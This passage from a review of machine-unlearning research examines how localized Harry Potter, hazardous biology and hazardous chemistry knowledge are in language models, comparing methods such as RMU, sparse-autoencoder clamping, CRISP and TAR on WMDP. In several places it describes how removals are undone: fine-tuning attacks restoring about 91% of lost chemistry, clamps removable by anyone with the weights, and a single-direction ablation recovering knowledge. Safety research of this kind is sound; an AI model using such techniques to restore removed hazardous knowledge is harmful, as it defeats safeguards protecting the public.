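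Most of the knowledge tested was therefore still in the model. Eldan and Russinovich had changed what the model tends to generate when a passage resembles the books, but had left much of what it can infer about them. This might be expected, since their procedure does not involve locating the weights that store the books. The failure of this one early method does not show that the knowledge is diffuse.

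Lynch and colleagues also found damage outside the target. Familiarity fell in four of five neighbouring domains, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. English mythology is clearly outside the target, though the films arguably belong to it. Even an invented world has related knowledge outside it, because its author built it partly from existing material.

### A map of 1,296 names

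Shah and Le (2025), in *The Limits of Obliviate*, suspected that the best-connected parts of the books survive unlearning better, since a model that has lost one association with Voldemort may still recall him through Harry, Dumbledore or the scar. They represented the domain as a graph with 1,296 entities and 35,922 links, linking two entities if they appear in the same chapter. An entity has about 55 neighbours on average.

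For each prompt, Shah and Le computed nine measures of connectedness from the entities it mentions and the links between them. They then gave the prompts to four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, after applying Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method to each. The most successful measure adds up the entities' influence on one another, counting it less the farther apart they are in the graph. The models gave more correct information about the books in response to prompts that scored higher on this measure, with a correlation of 0.77.

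That correlation may partly reflect wording, because Shah and Le also reworded the prompts in several persuasive styles, and the style that recovered the most knowledge also scored highest on connectedness. In a regression predicting factual recall, the effect of connectedness fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.065). The paper's text also contradicts its table on whether unlearning strengthened or weakened the link between connectedness and recall in one of the models.

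Shah and Le call connectedness "entanglement", but their graph links unwanted items only to other unwanted items. It contains no related knowledge worth keeping, such as English mythology or boarding schools, so deleting the whole graph would lose nothing of value. If the correlation holds up, it is evidence that the model can reach the same item by several routes, which is closer to spread than to entanglement.

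### Facts that share a passage

Entanglement with wanted knowledge is difficult to study in Harry Potter because researchers don't control how a model was first trained on the books. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using two datasets about fictitious people. One has 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 individuals, and the other has questions and answers about 200 authors. They fine-tuned models on the same facts written in different ways, then tried to remove some of the facts with standard unlearning methods.

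They ran each method at increasing strength and plotted how much of the retain set the model kept against how much of the forget set it kept. The area under this curve, adjusted for the model's initial performance on the facts, is about 0.5 if the model loses both sets at the same rate. Higher values mean more selective removal.

When each training text held a single fact, the area was generally around 0.6 or more. When the facts came in biographical paragraphs that mixed the forget set with the retain set, it was close to 0.5 in all but one of the main comparisons. In those paragraphs, the methods could destroy the target facts only by destroying their neighbours too. Removal was more selective when the forget set consisted of whole paragraphs, or when each fact in a mixed paragraph had its own sentence. Wu and colleagues suggest that facts in intertwined wording are learned together and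 are therefore hard to separate later.

Facts the model had learned from three paraphrases were also harder to remove than facts it had learned from one text. Removal became easier when the retain set had the paraphrases instead, or when both sets had them.

These findings concern facts that the models learned in fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether they also hold for facts learned in pretraining. If they do, Harry Potter is a favourable case for unlearning in one respect, because the forget set consists of entire books and few of their passages contain anything a developer needs to keep. A microbiology textbook is much less favourable, since a single paragraph may explain both how a bacterium causes disease and how to treat the infection.

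### Localized, or only easy to name

Methods that analyze the model's internals have had more success. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to split the value vectors of MLP neurons into features. It selects features whose associated words clearly belong to a concept, turns those features negative, and writes the altered vectors back into the weights. Across eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, this left Gemma 2 2B with 14.3% of its original accuracy on the concept and Llama 3.1 8B with 7.7%. On similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter, both models kept more than 84% of their original accuracy.

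After further training on related text that did not contain the answers, accuracy recovered to 51.5% and 65.4% of the original, compared with 93% or more for the four competing methods in Llama. The edits therefore seem to have reached only some of the stored knowledge.

How many features does a fictional world take up? Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, counted them for 18 concepts with a related technique, which extracts 100 features from each MLP layer of Gemma and 200 from each layer of Llama. These are the numbers of features that respond to words belonging to the concept, added up over all layers:

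| Concept | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Republic of Ireland | 6 | 28 |
| Harry Potter | 15 | 55 |
| World War II | 15 | 88 |
| Heroin | 30 | 75 |
| Uranium | 33 | 112 |
| Gun | 47 | 135 |
| Mean of 18 concepts | 28.2 | 90.3 |

Harry Potter has about half to two thirds as many features as the average concept. The counts depend on the technique and on the 300 Wikipedia sentences that represent each concept, so small differences mean little. Being fictional does not seem to be what makes a concept compact, since the Republic of Ireland, a real country with ties to a great deal of other knowledge, has fewer features than Harry Potter in both models.

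Names may matter more. Suslik and colleagues also edited the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. For each concept, they found the tokens most specific to it, never more than 0.14% of the vocabulary, and subtracted only the part of each vector related to the concept. In Llama, this alone cut average accuracy on four-option questions about the concepts from 84.4% to 45.8%, or from about 79% to about 28% after correcting for guessing. Accuracy on similar topics fell by only 7 points. Random noise of the same size in the same embeddings left accuracy on the concepts at 76.9%.

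A few dozen words thus give access to much of what a model can generate about a topic. However, Suslik and colleagues expect that a concept erased through its English tokens would remain available in other languages. Editing embeddings and MLPs together produced the most durable result. Retraining afterward raised Llama's average accuracy by only 6 points, to 35%.

Harry Potter is therefore fairly compact, but much of its reputation as an easy domain comes from its distinctive names. Researchers can use them to decide which texts to collect, which words to replace and which completions to count as failures. These names allowed Eldan and Russinovich to suppress the books almost completely by their own measure, although the model could still answer trivia questions about them. A low score on a domain with such distinctive names is weak evidence that the model stores the domain in one place.

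Technical fields tend to lack such distinctive names. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that these names probably helped them, and that non-fiction has fewer such terms and more abstract ideas. Shah and Le caution that models may encode fiction differently from factual information. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested eleven concepts and found that removal worked best for those with clear features of their own, such as golf and baseball. It worked less well for uranium, whose features were less clean. Replacing "Quidditch" with "Skyball" leaves a sentence that still makes sense and removes nothing the model needs. The word "enzyme" has no such substitute, and a model that learned to avoid it would lose much of harmless biology.

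## Biology

Researchers have tried more removal methods on biology than on any other hazardous domain. Biology shares some of the features that make Harry Potter easier to remove from a model. The names of viruses, genes and laboratory techniques are rare in ordinary text, so a keyword search finds many of the relevant documents. Much of the field also consists of facts that a student can memorize one at a time. But a doctor treating measles needs the words "virus", "host" and "transmission" as much as someone planning an attack does.

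### What WMDP-Bio covers

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions. Li and colleagues arranged their topics along a hypothetical path to a biological attack, from planning it through designing, building and testing an agent to releasing it. They focused on agents that could spread and cause a pandemic, and gave less attention to lethal but non-transmissible ones such as anthrax. Dual-use virology and viral vectors have 228 questions each, and research that makes existing pathogens more transmissible or virulent has 233. Another 135 cover knowledge that would give more people access to pathogens. The remaining 449 cover reverse genetics, which is the reconstruction of viruses from their genetic material, and the history of bioweapons and bioterrorism.

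Some of these questions cover knowledge that is hazardous only in a loose sense. One is about viral vectors, which are viruses altered to carry genes into cells. Gene therapy depends on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefit but see little value in giving the general public this knowledge. Another is about why bats in captivity carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. A student could work out from a first course in evolution that human activity exerts selective pressure.

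The multiple-choice format also makes some answers easy to guess. Farrell, Lau and Conmy found in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) that the longest option is correct in 42% of the questions. One of the small models they tested scored 44%, only two percentage points more than it would have scored by always picking the longest option.

RMU lowered scores on the 122 withheld questions in parallel with the public ones, although it was trained only on research papers and not on either set of questions. This supports WMDP-Bio as a proxy, but the comparison could have missed a small difference, since chance typically moves a guesser's score on 122 questions by about four points. The parallel fall also reflects a limitation of RMU, which cannot target knowledge precisely enough to separate dangerous virology from merely advanced virology. A method that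 could do so, and targeted only one of them, should have affected the two sets differently.

### How RMU scrambles a topic

RMU fine-tunes a model on two collections of text. For biology, the forget set consists of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and it includes the papers that the experts used to write the questions. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

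L = E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the vector that a chosen layer outputs at token t, h₀(t) is the original model's output there, and each E is an average over the tokens of one collection of text. The experimenter draws the unit vector u at random before training and keeps it fixed. The number c sets the length of the target vector, cu. The first term pulls the layer's output at every token of hazardous text towards this long, meaningless vector. The second term, weighted by α, penalizes changes to the layer's output on ordinary text.

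The length of the target matters because later layers rescale the vectors they receive before using them. Suppose a token's vector normally has length 10, and RMU has moved it close to a target of length 100. Even if a remainder of length 10 still carries information about the token, rescaling reduces it to about a tenth of its usual strength, so later layers receive nearly the same vector for every hazardous token.

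An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues then found that a random direction of the same length worked equally well, so the gain had come from the length. (The direction is less arbitrary than it sounds. Every entry of u is positive, so two random draws typically lie only about 41 degrees apart.)

RMU computes its loss at one layer and updates the weights of only that layer and the two before it. Changing these layers interrupts the computation, but it doesn't locate where the model stores its biology knowledge. A successful RMU run is therefore evidence that the model's activations distinguish biology from other topics by an early layer, but it doesn't establish that the facts are stored there.

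### The loss of virology

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models in 2024, removing biology and cybersecurity together. These are the accuracies before and after, in percent:

| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, college biology | MMLU, virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
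| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

This was a large advance at the time. The best of three older methods on Zephyr left WMDP-Bio accuracy at 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score by seven points. But RMU also did heavy damage to a neighboring subject, virology. After correcting for guessing, Zephyr's accuracy fell from about 52% to 8% on WMDP-Bio, and from about 37% to 1% on virology questions from a general academic test. The proportional loss was larger in virology than in the knowledge RMU was supposed to remove. Accuracy in college biology, which is less closely related to the target, fell only from about 57% to 51%.

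The virology scores partly reflect the choice of retain set, so they don't by themselves show that hazardous and ordinary virology are entangled in the model. Wikitext covers every subject a little, so almost nothing in the training preserved the model's virology, as Li and colleagues note. They had also prepared a retain set of general biology papers but didn't use it, because RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets differed clearly in content. When the two were similar, training on the retain set tended to reteach the model what training on the forget set was removing. This is better evidence of entanglement than the virology scores, because it suggests that preserving one body of knowledge helps to preserve the other.

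In the same experiments, the unlearned Yi model had evidently learned a boundary within biology. Its activations kept roughly their normal length on general biology papers, although training had never included those papers. However, Li and colleagues had used keywords to exclude their biosecurity topics from the papers, so the boundary may lie between virology and the rest of biology. The experiments don't show that the model separates harmful from harmless virology.

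The evidence conflicts on how much knowledge RMU removed. Linear probes on the activations of the unlearned models did only slightly better than chance at every layer. An automated attack that searches for a string of characters to unlock an answer needed fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi model. On the unlearned model it still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, though Li and colleagues tried only one biology prompt. But Farrell and colleagues cite an analysis by Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, who recovered a significant fraction of the knowledge by removing a single direction from the activations. On this account, RMU works partly by having the early layers detect a hazardous prompt and add a large vector that drowns out everything else. That would explain why the probes did poorly and why the knowledge was easy to recover.

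### One feature for natural selection

RMU gives little insight into what it changes inside a model. Farrell and colleagues wanted a method that people could inspect, so they used sparse autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, to find features that represent hazardous biology, and then intervened on those features. They worked with two small Google models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it.

Farrell and colleagues first kept only the questions that Gemma-2b-it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options, since a model that has learned an answer should choose it wherever it appears in the list. The model answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly in the standard order, but only 172 in every order. Some guesses still passed this filter. For 39 of the 172 questions, the model chose the right option in every order even when it was shown only the options.

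The case study examines feature 9163, at layer 9 of 18 in gemma-2b-it. The feature is active on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and fitness, and strongly active on the correct answer to the question about captive bats. The intervention, called clamping, sets the feature to a fixed value only on tokens where it is active. If that value is negative, the decoder subtracts the feature's direction from the residual stream instead of adding it.

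Setting the feature to zero, which is ordinary ablation, had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. Clamping it to −5 changed little. Between −10 and −15 the probability of the right answer began to fall, and at about −20 the model gave one of the wrong answers a probability above 0.99. Loss on ordinary web text barely rose, and accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions held steady down to −30. When Farrell and colleagues clamped random features that were also active on this prompt, it either had no effect or caused large side effects.

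This is a lot of control for one feature in 16,000, but it does not show that the feature holds the knowledge. The model gives the same answer when the feature is switched off, so it must be able to reach that answer without it. The clamp works at a value almost twice as large as the feature's highest natural activation and opposite in sign, which the model never produces by itself. An intervention can override a fact at a site the fact does not depend on, as with editing a landmark's city.

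The clamp also made the model confidently wrong, whereas a model that had only lost the fact would presumably have been unsure. It made the model fail in 19 of the 24 orders of the options, compared with about 18 for random guessing. Other combinations of features and questions produced between 2 and 24 failures.

### Ten features, or fifty

Farrell and colleagues had to select features automatically to cover the whole domain. They discarded any feature that fired on more than about 1% of tokens in Wikipedia text and ranked the rest by how often they fired on the WMDP papers about hazardous biology. They then clamped the top 10, 20 or 50 features at layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it.

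The larger interventions lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy about as far as RMU did, with a smaller increase in loss on web text. But they reduced accuracy more on unrelated multiple-choice questions about high-school history, geography, computer science and human aging. Intervening on ten features gave a lower loss than intervening on 20 or 50, for a similar effect. In the older model, selecting features by their influence on the right answers produced slightly fewer side effects but risked overfitting to particular questions. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the interventions would have to improve greatly before this approach could compete.

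They deliberately chose control questions from outside biology. This is a reasonable way to check that the model can still answer multiple-choice questions at all, but it doesn't show how the model's knowledge of vaccines, infectious disease or cell biology changed. Because the contrast text was Wikipedia, a feature for biology in general would easily have passed their filter.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the directions of their selected features mattered. They still used the SAE's encoder to detect those features, but each time one fired, they pushed the activations along the decoder direction of a random feature instead. In gemma-2-2b-it, the unlearning became much weaker and the loss on web text rose, so the particular directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the real ones. It seems that the features served as a detector in that model, and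 that any large disturbance to the activations would then have produced the unlearning.

The results also depend on the quality of the autoencoder, so researchers now use unlearning tests to grade autoencoders. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a new autoencoder design, clamps WMDP-Bio features to negative values and takes the best unlearning score among settings that keep accuracy on the MMLU control questions above 99%. If a better autoencoder makes biology knowledge easier to remove from the same model, some of the entanglement in earlier results came from the autoencoder.

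### Better trade-offs

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, compared the hazardous papers with the general biology papers from WMDP, so a feature for biology in general should no longer qualify. They also clamped a feature only when its activation passed a small threshold, because activations are seldom exactly zero and the original rule triggered too often.

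They tried two versions on gemma-2-2b. "Clamp Prime" sets the selected biology features to a large negative value. If any of ten biology features passes the threshold, "Refusal Clamp" instead clamps one other feature, which an automated labeling tool had associated with refusing requests. The combined score below multiplies the share of MMLU performance that the model kept by the share of WMDP-Bio performance that it lost, both measured above chance.

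| | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU performance kept | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 58.6% | 100% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 100% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime (5 features) | 29.9% | 93% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp (10 features) | 27.2% | 88% | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp scores less than 0.02 higher than RMU. It makes the model forget more, but the model loses an eighth of its general performance. Whether that is a better trade-off depends on how much the harmless answers matter. Khoriaty and colleagues present the method as an improvement on earlier clamping and roughly equal to RMU, which seems right. They also note that anyone with access to the weights can quickly remove the clamp.

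Refusal Clamp provides odder evidence about localization, because it detects biology but doesn't alter the model's representation of it. Instead, it pushes the refusal feature in the negative direction, which should make refusals less likely. Under an adversarial prompt, the clamped model produced gibberish, as the RMU model did. The size of the push probably disabled the model, with the feature's meaning playing little part, but Khoriaty and colleagues didn't test a random feature in its place.

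*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025), a method from later the same year, permanently changes the model's weights. It selects features that fire on many more tokens in the hazardous papers than in general biology papers and whose total activation is also much higher there. It then fine-tunes the model to lower the activation of these features on hazardous text. Two further terms in the loss keep the model's activations close to their original values, one on the general biology papers and the other on 20 harmless sentences about subjects such as vaccines and immunity. The second term is meant to keep the model's prose readable on topics close to the hazardous material.

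They searched 200 settings for each method. The table gives accuracies in percent, with another model's ratings of fluency on harmless prompts about biology:

| | WMDP-Bio | School and college biology | MMLU | Fluency, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| with RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| with CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
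| with RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| with CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

In Llama, CRISP removed more dangerous knowledge than RMU, and general biology scores fell by less than three points, compared with nine under RMU. In Gemma, CRISP removed slightly less than RMU but kept nearly all general biology knowledge. When asked to continue a statement that viruses need host cells to replicate, Llama with RMU produced ungrammatical repetition, while Llama with CRISP explained how viral proteins alter the cell. Even with CRISP, both Llama and Gemma were much less fluent than the original models.

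These results are the best evidence that a model's hazardous biology can be separated from the rest, but their retain test is weak. Ashuach and colleagues tested retention on high-school and college biology, and college biology had also survived RMU fairly well in 2024. They don't report a separate score for MMLU virology, which RMU had wiped out in Zephyr and Yi.

### Hazard or vocabulary

Researchers can inspect the features that CRISP selects by listing the words that each one makes more probable. In one late layer of Llama, the top words for features in the hazardous group include "virus", "host", "spread", "antigen", "spike" and "mosquito". In Gemma, they include "infection", "vaccine" and "pandemic". The features that activate more on harmless papers concern hearts, brains, bones and research methods. Ashuach and colleagues describe the hazardous group as capturing harmful biosecurity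 concepts, and take the contrast between the groups as a sign that the method is precise.

The same lists may simply describe virology. The word "vaccine" is harmless, and a feature for it is useful to a nurse. This outcome is likely because of how researchers build the two collections of text. The hazardous papers are about viruses and the harmless ones come from a set that excludes the biosecurity keywords, so the features that best distinguish the collections will be those for viruses, whatever the model knows about weapons. If the features do represent virology, suppressing them removes access to the whole subject, including the hazardous facts. RMU's effect on MMLU virology fits this reading, as does the evolution feature that controlled the answer about bats.

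Differences in style could mislead the selection in a similar way. In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on SAE features and replaced the model's answer with "I don't know" whenever the detector fired. They tested it on cybersecurity and fictitious authors, but not on biology, and attributed some of its remaining false alarms to the style of the responses in the training data. Comparing research papers with Wikipedia risks the same error, because the two differ in much more than subject.

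There is also a reasonable case that hazardous biology can be separated from harmless biology. Suppressing features chosen by contrast with harmless biology papers still brought accuracy on WMDP-Bio close to chance, so the model does separate infection and its mechanisms from the rest of the field. A feature that makes "virus" more probable may represent something narrower than the word, because the list of words a feature promotes is weak evidence of the contexts in which it fires. For example, an automated tool had labeled one feature in Gemma as being about flowers and another as being about financial crises, but Ashuach and colleagues found that the first also fires on text about the replication of viral genomes and the second also fires on reports of poisonings and terrorist attacks. In addition, CRISP lowers its chosen features only on hazardous text and is designed to leave all activations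 unchanged on harmless text. If the harmless text included enough virology, the model might learn to distinguish it from hazardous virology.

To decide between the readings, researchers would need harmless and hazardous questions that share a vocabulary. The harmless questions might be about diagnosing an infection or choosing a vaccine, and the hazardous ones about enhancing the same virus. If an intervention lowered only the scores on the hazardous questions, the features it altered would represent more than the subject. None of the SAE experiments on biology described here included such a test. All of them used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which contain much less knowledge of virology than the largest models.

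How localized biological knowledge is may well vary by topic. Li and colleagues argue that knowledge of historical bioweapons programs could be removed without much harm to general biology knowledge or to work on countermeasures. Such knowledge consists largely of names, places and dates, and resembles the facts about people and landmarks that can be removed from models one at a time. They also warn that memorized facts may be overrepresented in WMDP-Bio, because many questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Removing those facts could leave a model's understanding of the underlying biology intact.

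Some WMDP-Bio questions instead test practical laboratory knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment. Like sterile technique, this knowledge is useful for both harmless and harmful work. Medical and harmful uses of viral vectors may also depend on the same facts. These experiments report a single score for all of WMDP-Bio, so a method that removed only the history of bioweapons could get the same score as one that removed only laboratory knowledge.

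## Chemistry

Chemistry is the least tested of the three hazardous domains. Researchers have switched off attention heads while models answered chemistry questions, and developers have filtered chemical text out of training data, but researchers have tried to remove hazardous chemistry knowledge from a trained model in only a few experiments.

The main obstacle is that no public forget set exists for WMDP's chemistry questions, which is why *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) left them out. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), *UnlearningSoup* (2026) and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) all mention the chemistry questions but measure forgetting only on biology and cybersecurity. A language model could perhaps write the missing texts, since *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) found that generated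 forget sets worked about as well as expert-made ones in three domains. But publishing a collection of texts about chemical weapons would carry its own risks.

### What WMDP-Chem covers

The chemistry part of WMDP has 408 questions, compared with 1,273 for biology and 1,987 for cybersecurity. Li and colleagues based the chemistry questions on the steps of an attack with a chemical weapon or an explosive, from obtaining materials to deploying it.

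| Category | Questions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 127 | Basic science of the materials and their properties |
| Synthesis | 78 | Ways of preparing compounds |
| Deployment mechanisms | 65 | Devices and means of dispersal |
| Miscellaneous | 42 | Related compounds, and how responders would react |
| Sourcing | 41 | Access to starting materials |
| Analysis and verification | 21 | Checks of identity and purity |
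| Purification | 19 | Cleaning up a crude product |
| Bypassing detection | 15 | Avoiding the attention of the authorities |

Questions about sourcing and detection involve little chemistry. They depend on knowledge of suppliers, regulations and transport security, which a model may store quite differently from knowledge of reactions.

The small number of questions also makes scores less precise. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which tested four open models, the margins of error were 4.2 to 4.6 points in chemistry and about half that in biology.

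### A judgment about cost

Li and colleagues removed knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from their models, but not knowledge of chemistry. They considered the chemistry questions useful for measuring hazard, but were unsure whether the safety benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh "the costs on general model capabilities".

The benefit would be small if something other than knowledge stops most attackers. Li and colleagues stress such obstacles in chemistry. Someone without access to a regulated laboratory would struggle to buy the materials and control the conditions that many reactions need.

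Unlearning hazardous chemistry would do a lot of damage to a model's other knowledge if the two were entangled. Li and colleagues' decision not to try it therefore implies a guess that they are, perhaps more so than in biology, where unlearning removed most of their models' knowledge of virology. The guess is reasonable, since the largest category of questions covers basic science. But they did not test it, because they never ran an unlearning method on chemical text.

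After RMU removed the other two domains, Zephyr's chemistry score was unchanged at 45.8%, Mixtral's fell from 55.2% to 54.7%, and Yi's fell from 58.6% to 55.4%. Hazardous chemistry knowledge therefore hardly depended on what RMU disrupted in these models.

By contrast, an older method called SSD cut Zephyr's chemistry score to 33.8%, a loss of more than half after correcting for guessing. SSD weakens the parameters that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. It also removed about half of the model's above-chance score on MMLU, so chemistry probably fell because the model got worse overall, not because chemistry is entangled with the other two domains.

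### Removing chemistry from Llama 3

Later in 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on WMDP, did apply unlearning to chemistry in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They wanted to remove knowledge so thoroughly that someone with the weights could not restore it by further training. They worked on Llama 3 8B, one domain at a time, and used a private collection of hazardous chemical texts for chemistry.

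Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), has two stages. The first pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RMU does, but with a different vector for each kind of token and at every layer. The second runs 750 rounds of simulated attack. In each round, the training program fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text. It then adjusts the original weights so that the model's predictions on hazardous text would stay as uncertain as possible even after such an attack. Another loss term preserves the model's behaviour on other text.

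Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished models with 26 kinds of fine-tuning in biology and 24 in each of the other domains, usually for 500 steps. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the average over all attacks in the third column.

| | WMDP, own domain | Same, after attacks | MMLU, unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, unmodified | 70.5 | – | 67.3 |
| with RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
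| with TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry, unmodified | 47.8 | – | 68.2 |
| with RMU | 27.5 | 46.0 | 67.6 |
| with TAR | 28.4 | 27.1 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity, unmodified | 46.4 | – | 68.2 |
| with RMU | 29.5 | 42.2 | 66.8 |
| with TAR | 23.6 | 28.6 | 60.7 |

RMU brought chemistry accuracy close to chance and lowered the MMLU score by 0.6 points, a smaller drop than in either of the other domains. This is some evidence that, at least in a model of this size, unlearning chemistry does little harm to general capabilities. However, the MMLU score excludes the subjects related to each domain. For chemistry, these are presumably school and college chemistry, where entanglement would be most visible. A biology score calculated in the same way would not have shown the collapse in virology.

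RMU also seems to have hidden the knowledge more than removed it. The attacks restored about 91% of the points the model had lost in chemistry, compared with 86% in biology and 75% in cybersecurity. Part of the recovery could be new learning, because most of the attacks used hazardous chemical text.

With TAR, the chemistry score stayed at 27.1% after the attacks, while the biology score rose to 35.2%. The biology attacks included hazardous texts unlike any used in TAR's training, and Tamirisa and colleagues could not obtain an equally good extra collection for chemistry, so the difference does not show that chemistry is easier to erase. They also report that models which resisted the attacks did poorly on the MMLU questions afterwards. An attacked model may therefore fail at chemistry because the attack has damaged it generally. Such a failure is useful for security, but it is not evidence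 that the knowledge was in one removable place.

TAR's effect on MMLU is hard to interpret for similar reasons. It lowered the score by 11.7 points in chemistry, 12.6 in biology and 7.5 in cybersecurity. RMU achieved a similar chemistry score before the attacks while lowering MMLU by less than a point, so most of TAR's drop must come from making the removal durable. Durable removal might lower MMLU this much because the dangerous knowledge is entangled with ordinary knowledge, or because this kind of training is crude. No collection of harmless chemistry helped to preserve the model's ordinary knowledge of the subject.

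### Rankings that change with the method

Two papers from 2026 report results for chemistry separately. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on two 8-billion-parameter models. Their own method, MANSU, uses gradients to estimate which MLPs contribute most to answers on the forget set, and restricts unlearning to the top ten. It leaves alone the parameters that matter most for the retain set, then enlarges the smallest changes so that compressing the weights to four bits cannot undo them. MANSU changes about 3.2% of Llama's parameters.

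*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) instead looks for neurons that are influential when the model generates unsupported statements, and learns to dampen them. It deserves less weight because its code is not public and the figure illustrating its central hypothesis plots simulated data.

| Source and method | Model | WMDP-Chem, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadhu and colleagues: gradient ascent | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3 → 49.3 | 60.3 → 55.0 |
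| NPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3 → 25.3 | 60.3 → 53.8 |
| SimNPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3 → 23.3 | 60.3 → 19.5 |
| LUNAR | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3 → 48.1 | 60.3 → 57.1 |
| MANSU | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3 → 33.3 | 60.3 → 58.4 |
| MANSU | Qwen3 8B | 56.0 → 30.7 | 74.1 → 71.4 |
| *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*: RMU | Zephyr 7B | 48.6 → 28.3 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
| its own method | Zephyr 7B | 48.6 → 23.9 | 58.6 → 57.7 |

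Several methods can therefore bring chemistry accuracy close to 25% while lowering MMLU by a few points. The Zephyr results give one MMLU score for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity together, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from removing chemistry.

How chemistry compares with the other domains depends on the unlearning method and the model. Gradient ascent, which trains the model against the forget set, removed 14% of Llama's above-chance score in chemistry and 98% in biology, although in biology it also destroyed the model's general ability. NPO, which penalizes the unwanted answers while keeping the model close to its original behaviour, removed 99% in chemistry and 62% in biology. MANSU removed between 65% and 71% in all three domains in Llama, but in Qwen it removed 82% in chemistry, 34% in biology and 14% in cybersecurity. We would expect less variation if chemistry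 were inherently more or less compact than biology.

In a similarly surprising result from Tamirisa and colleagues, a baseline that trains the model to be maximally uncertain about hazardous text lowered the biology score from 70.5% to 33.2% but left chemistry slightly higher than before, at 50.0%. The forget sets differed in source, size and quality, so some of the apparent differences between domains may be due to the text used.

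Sadhu and colleagues also tested a retain split of WMDP-Chem, the closest any of these experiments comes to testing adjacent knowledge. MANSU lowered Llama's score on this split from 53.3% to 39.8%, and NPO lowered it to 26.9%, almost as far as it lowered the score on the questions to be forgotten. Neither method cleanly separated one part of the domain from another. These comparisons are rough because, in each domain, the paper lists exactly the same starting score for both splits.

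*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) covers far more models, including some specialized in chemistry, and brings all of them to about 25%. Its method corrupts the prompt's embeddings, so the results provide no evidence about where the weights store chemistry.

All the models in the table contained relatively little knowledge of hazardous chemistry to begin with. Corrected for guessing, their scores ranged from 31% to 41%. The four models in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* scored between 53% and 69%, and their additional knowledge may not be as easy to remove.

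### Names and reactions

There are good reasons to expect hazardous chemistry to be compact, and equally good reasons to expect the opposite.

Chemical weapons and their precursors are specific substances. A model might store facts about a nerve agent much as it stores which sport an athlete plays. If so, a developer could remove knowledge of the dangerous substances one by one and leave the rest of the model's chemistry intact. But the reactions that produce chemical weapons also produce medicines, pesticides and dyes, and a model that has learned why a certain type of bond breaks can apply this to any compound that contains one. This knowledge is entangled with legitimate chemistry, just as sterile technique is entangled with legitimate biology.

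Even knowledge about named substances may be less localized than it seems. Suslik and colleagues counted more features for both uranium and heroin than for Harry Potter. Named substances have connections to medicine, industry, law and history that athletes mostly lack.

Removing the names might also not be enough. A model that has lost every memorized fact about a compound could still work out some of its properties from its structure if it has kept the general principles. Written reasoning already helps models get around the ablation of simple facts, and it would probably help more in chemistry, where so much follows from rules.

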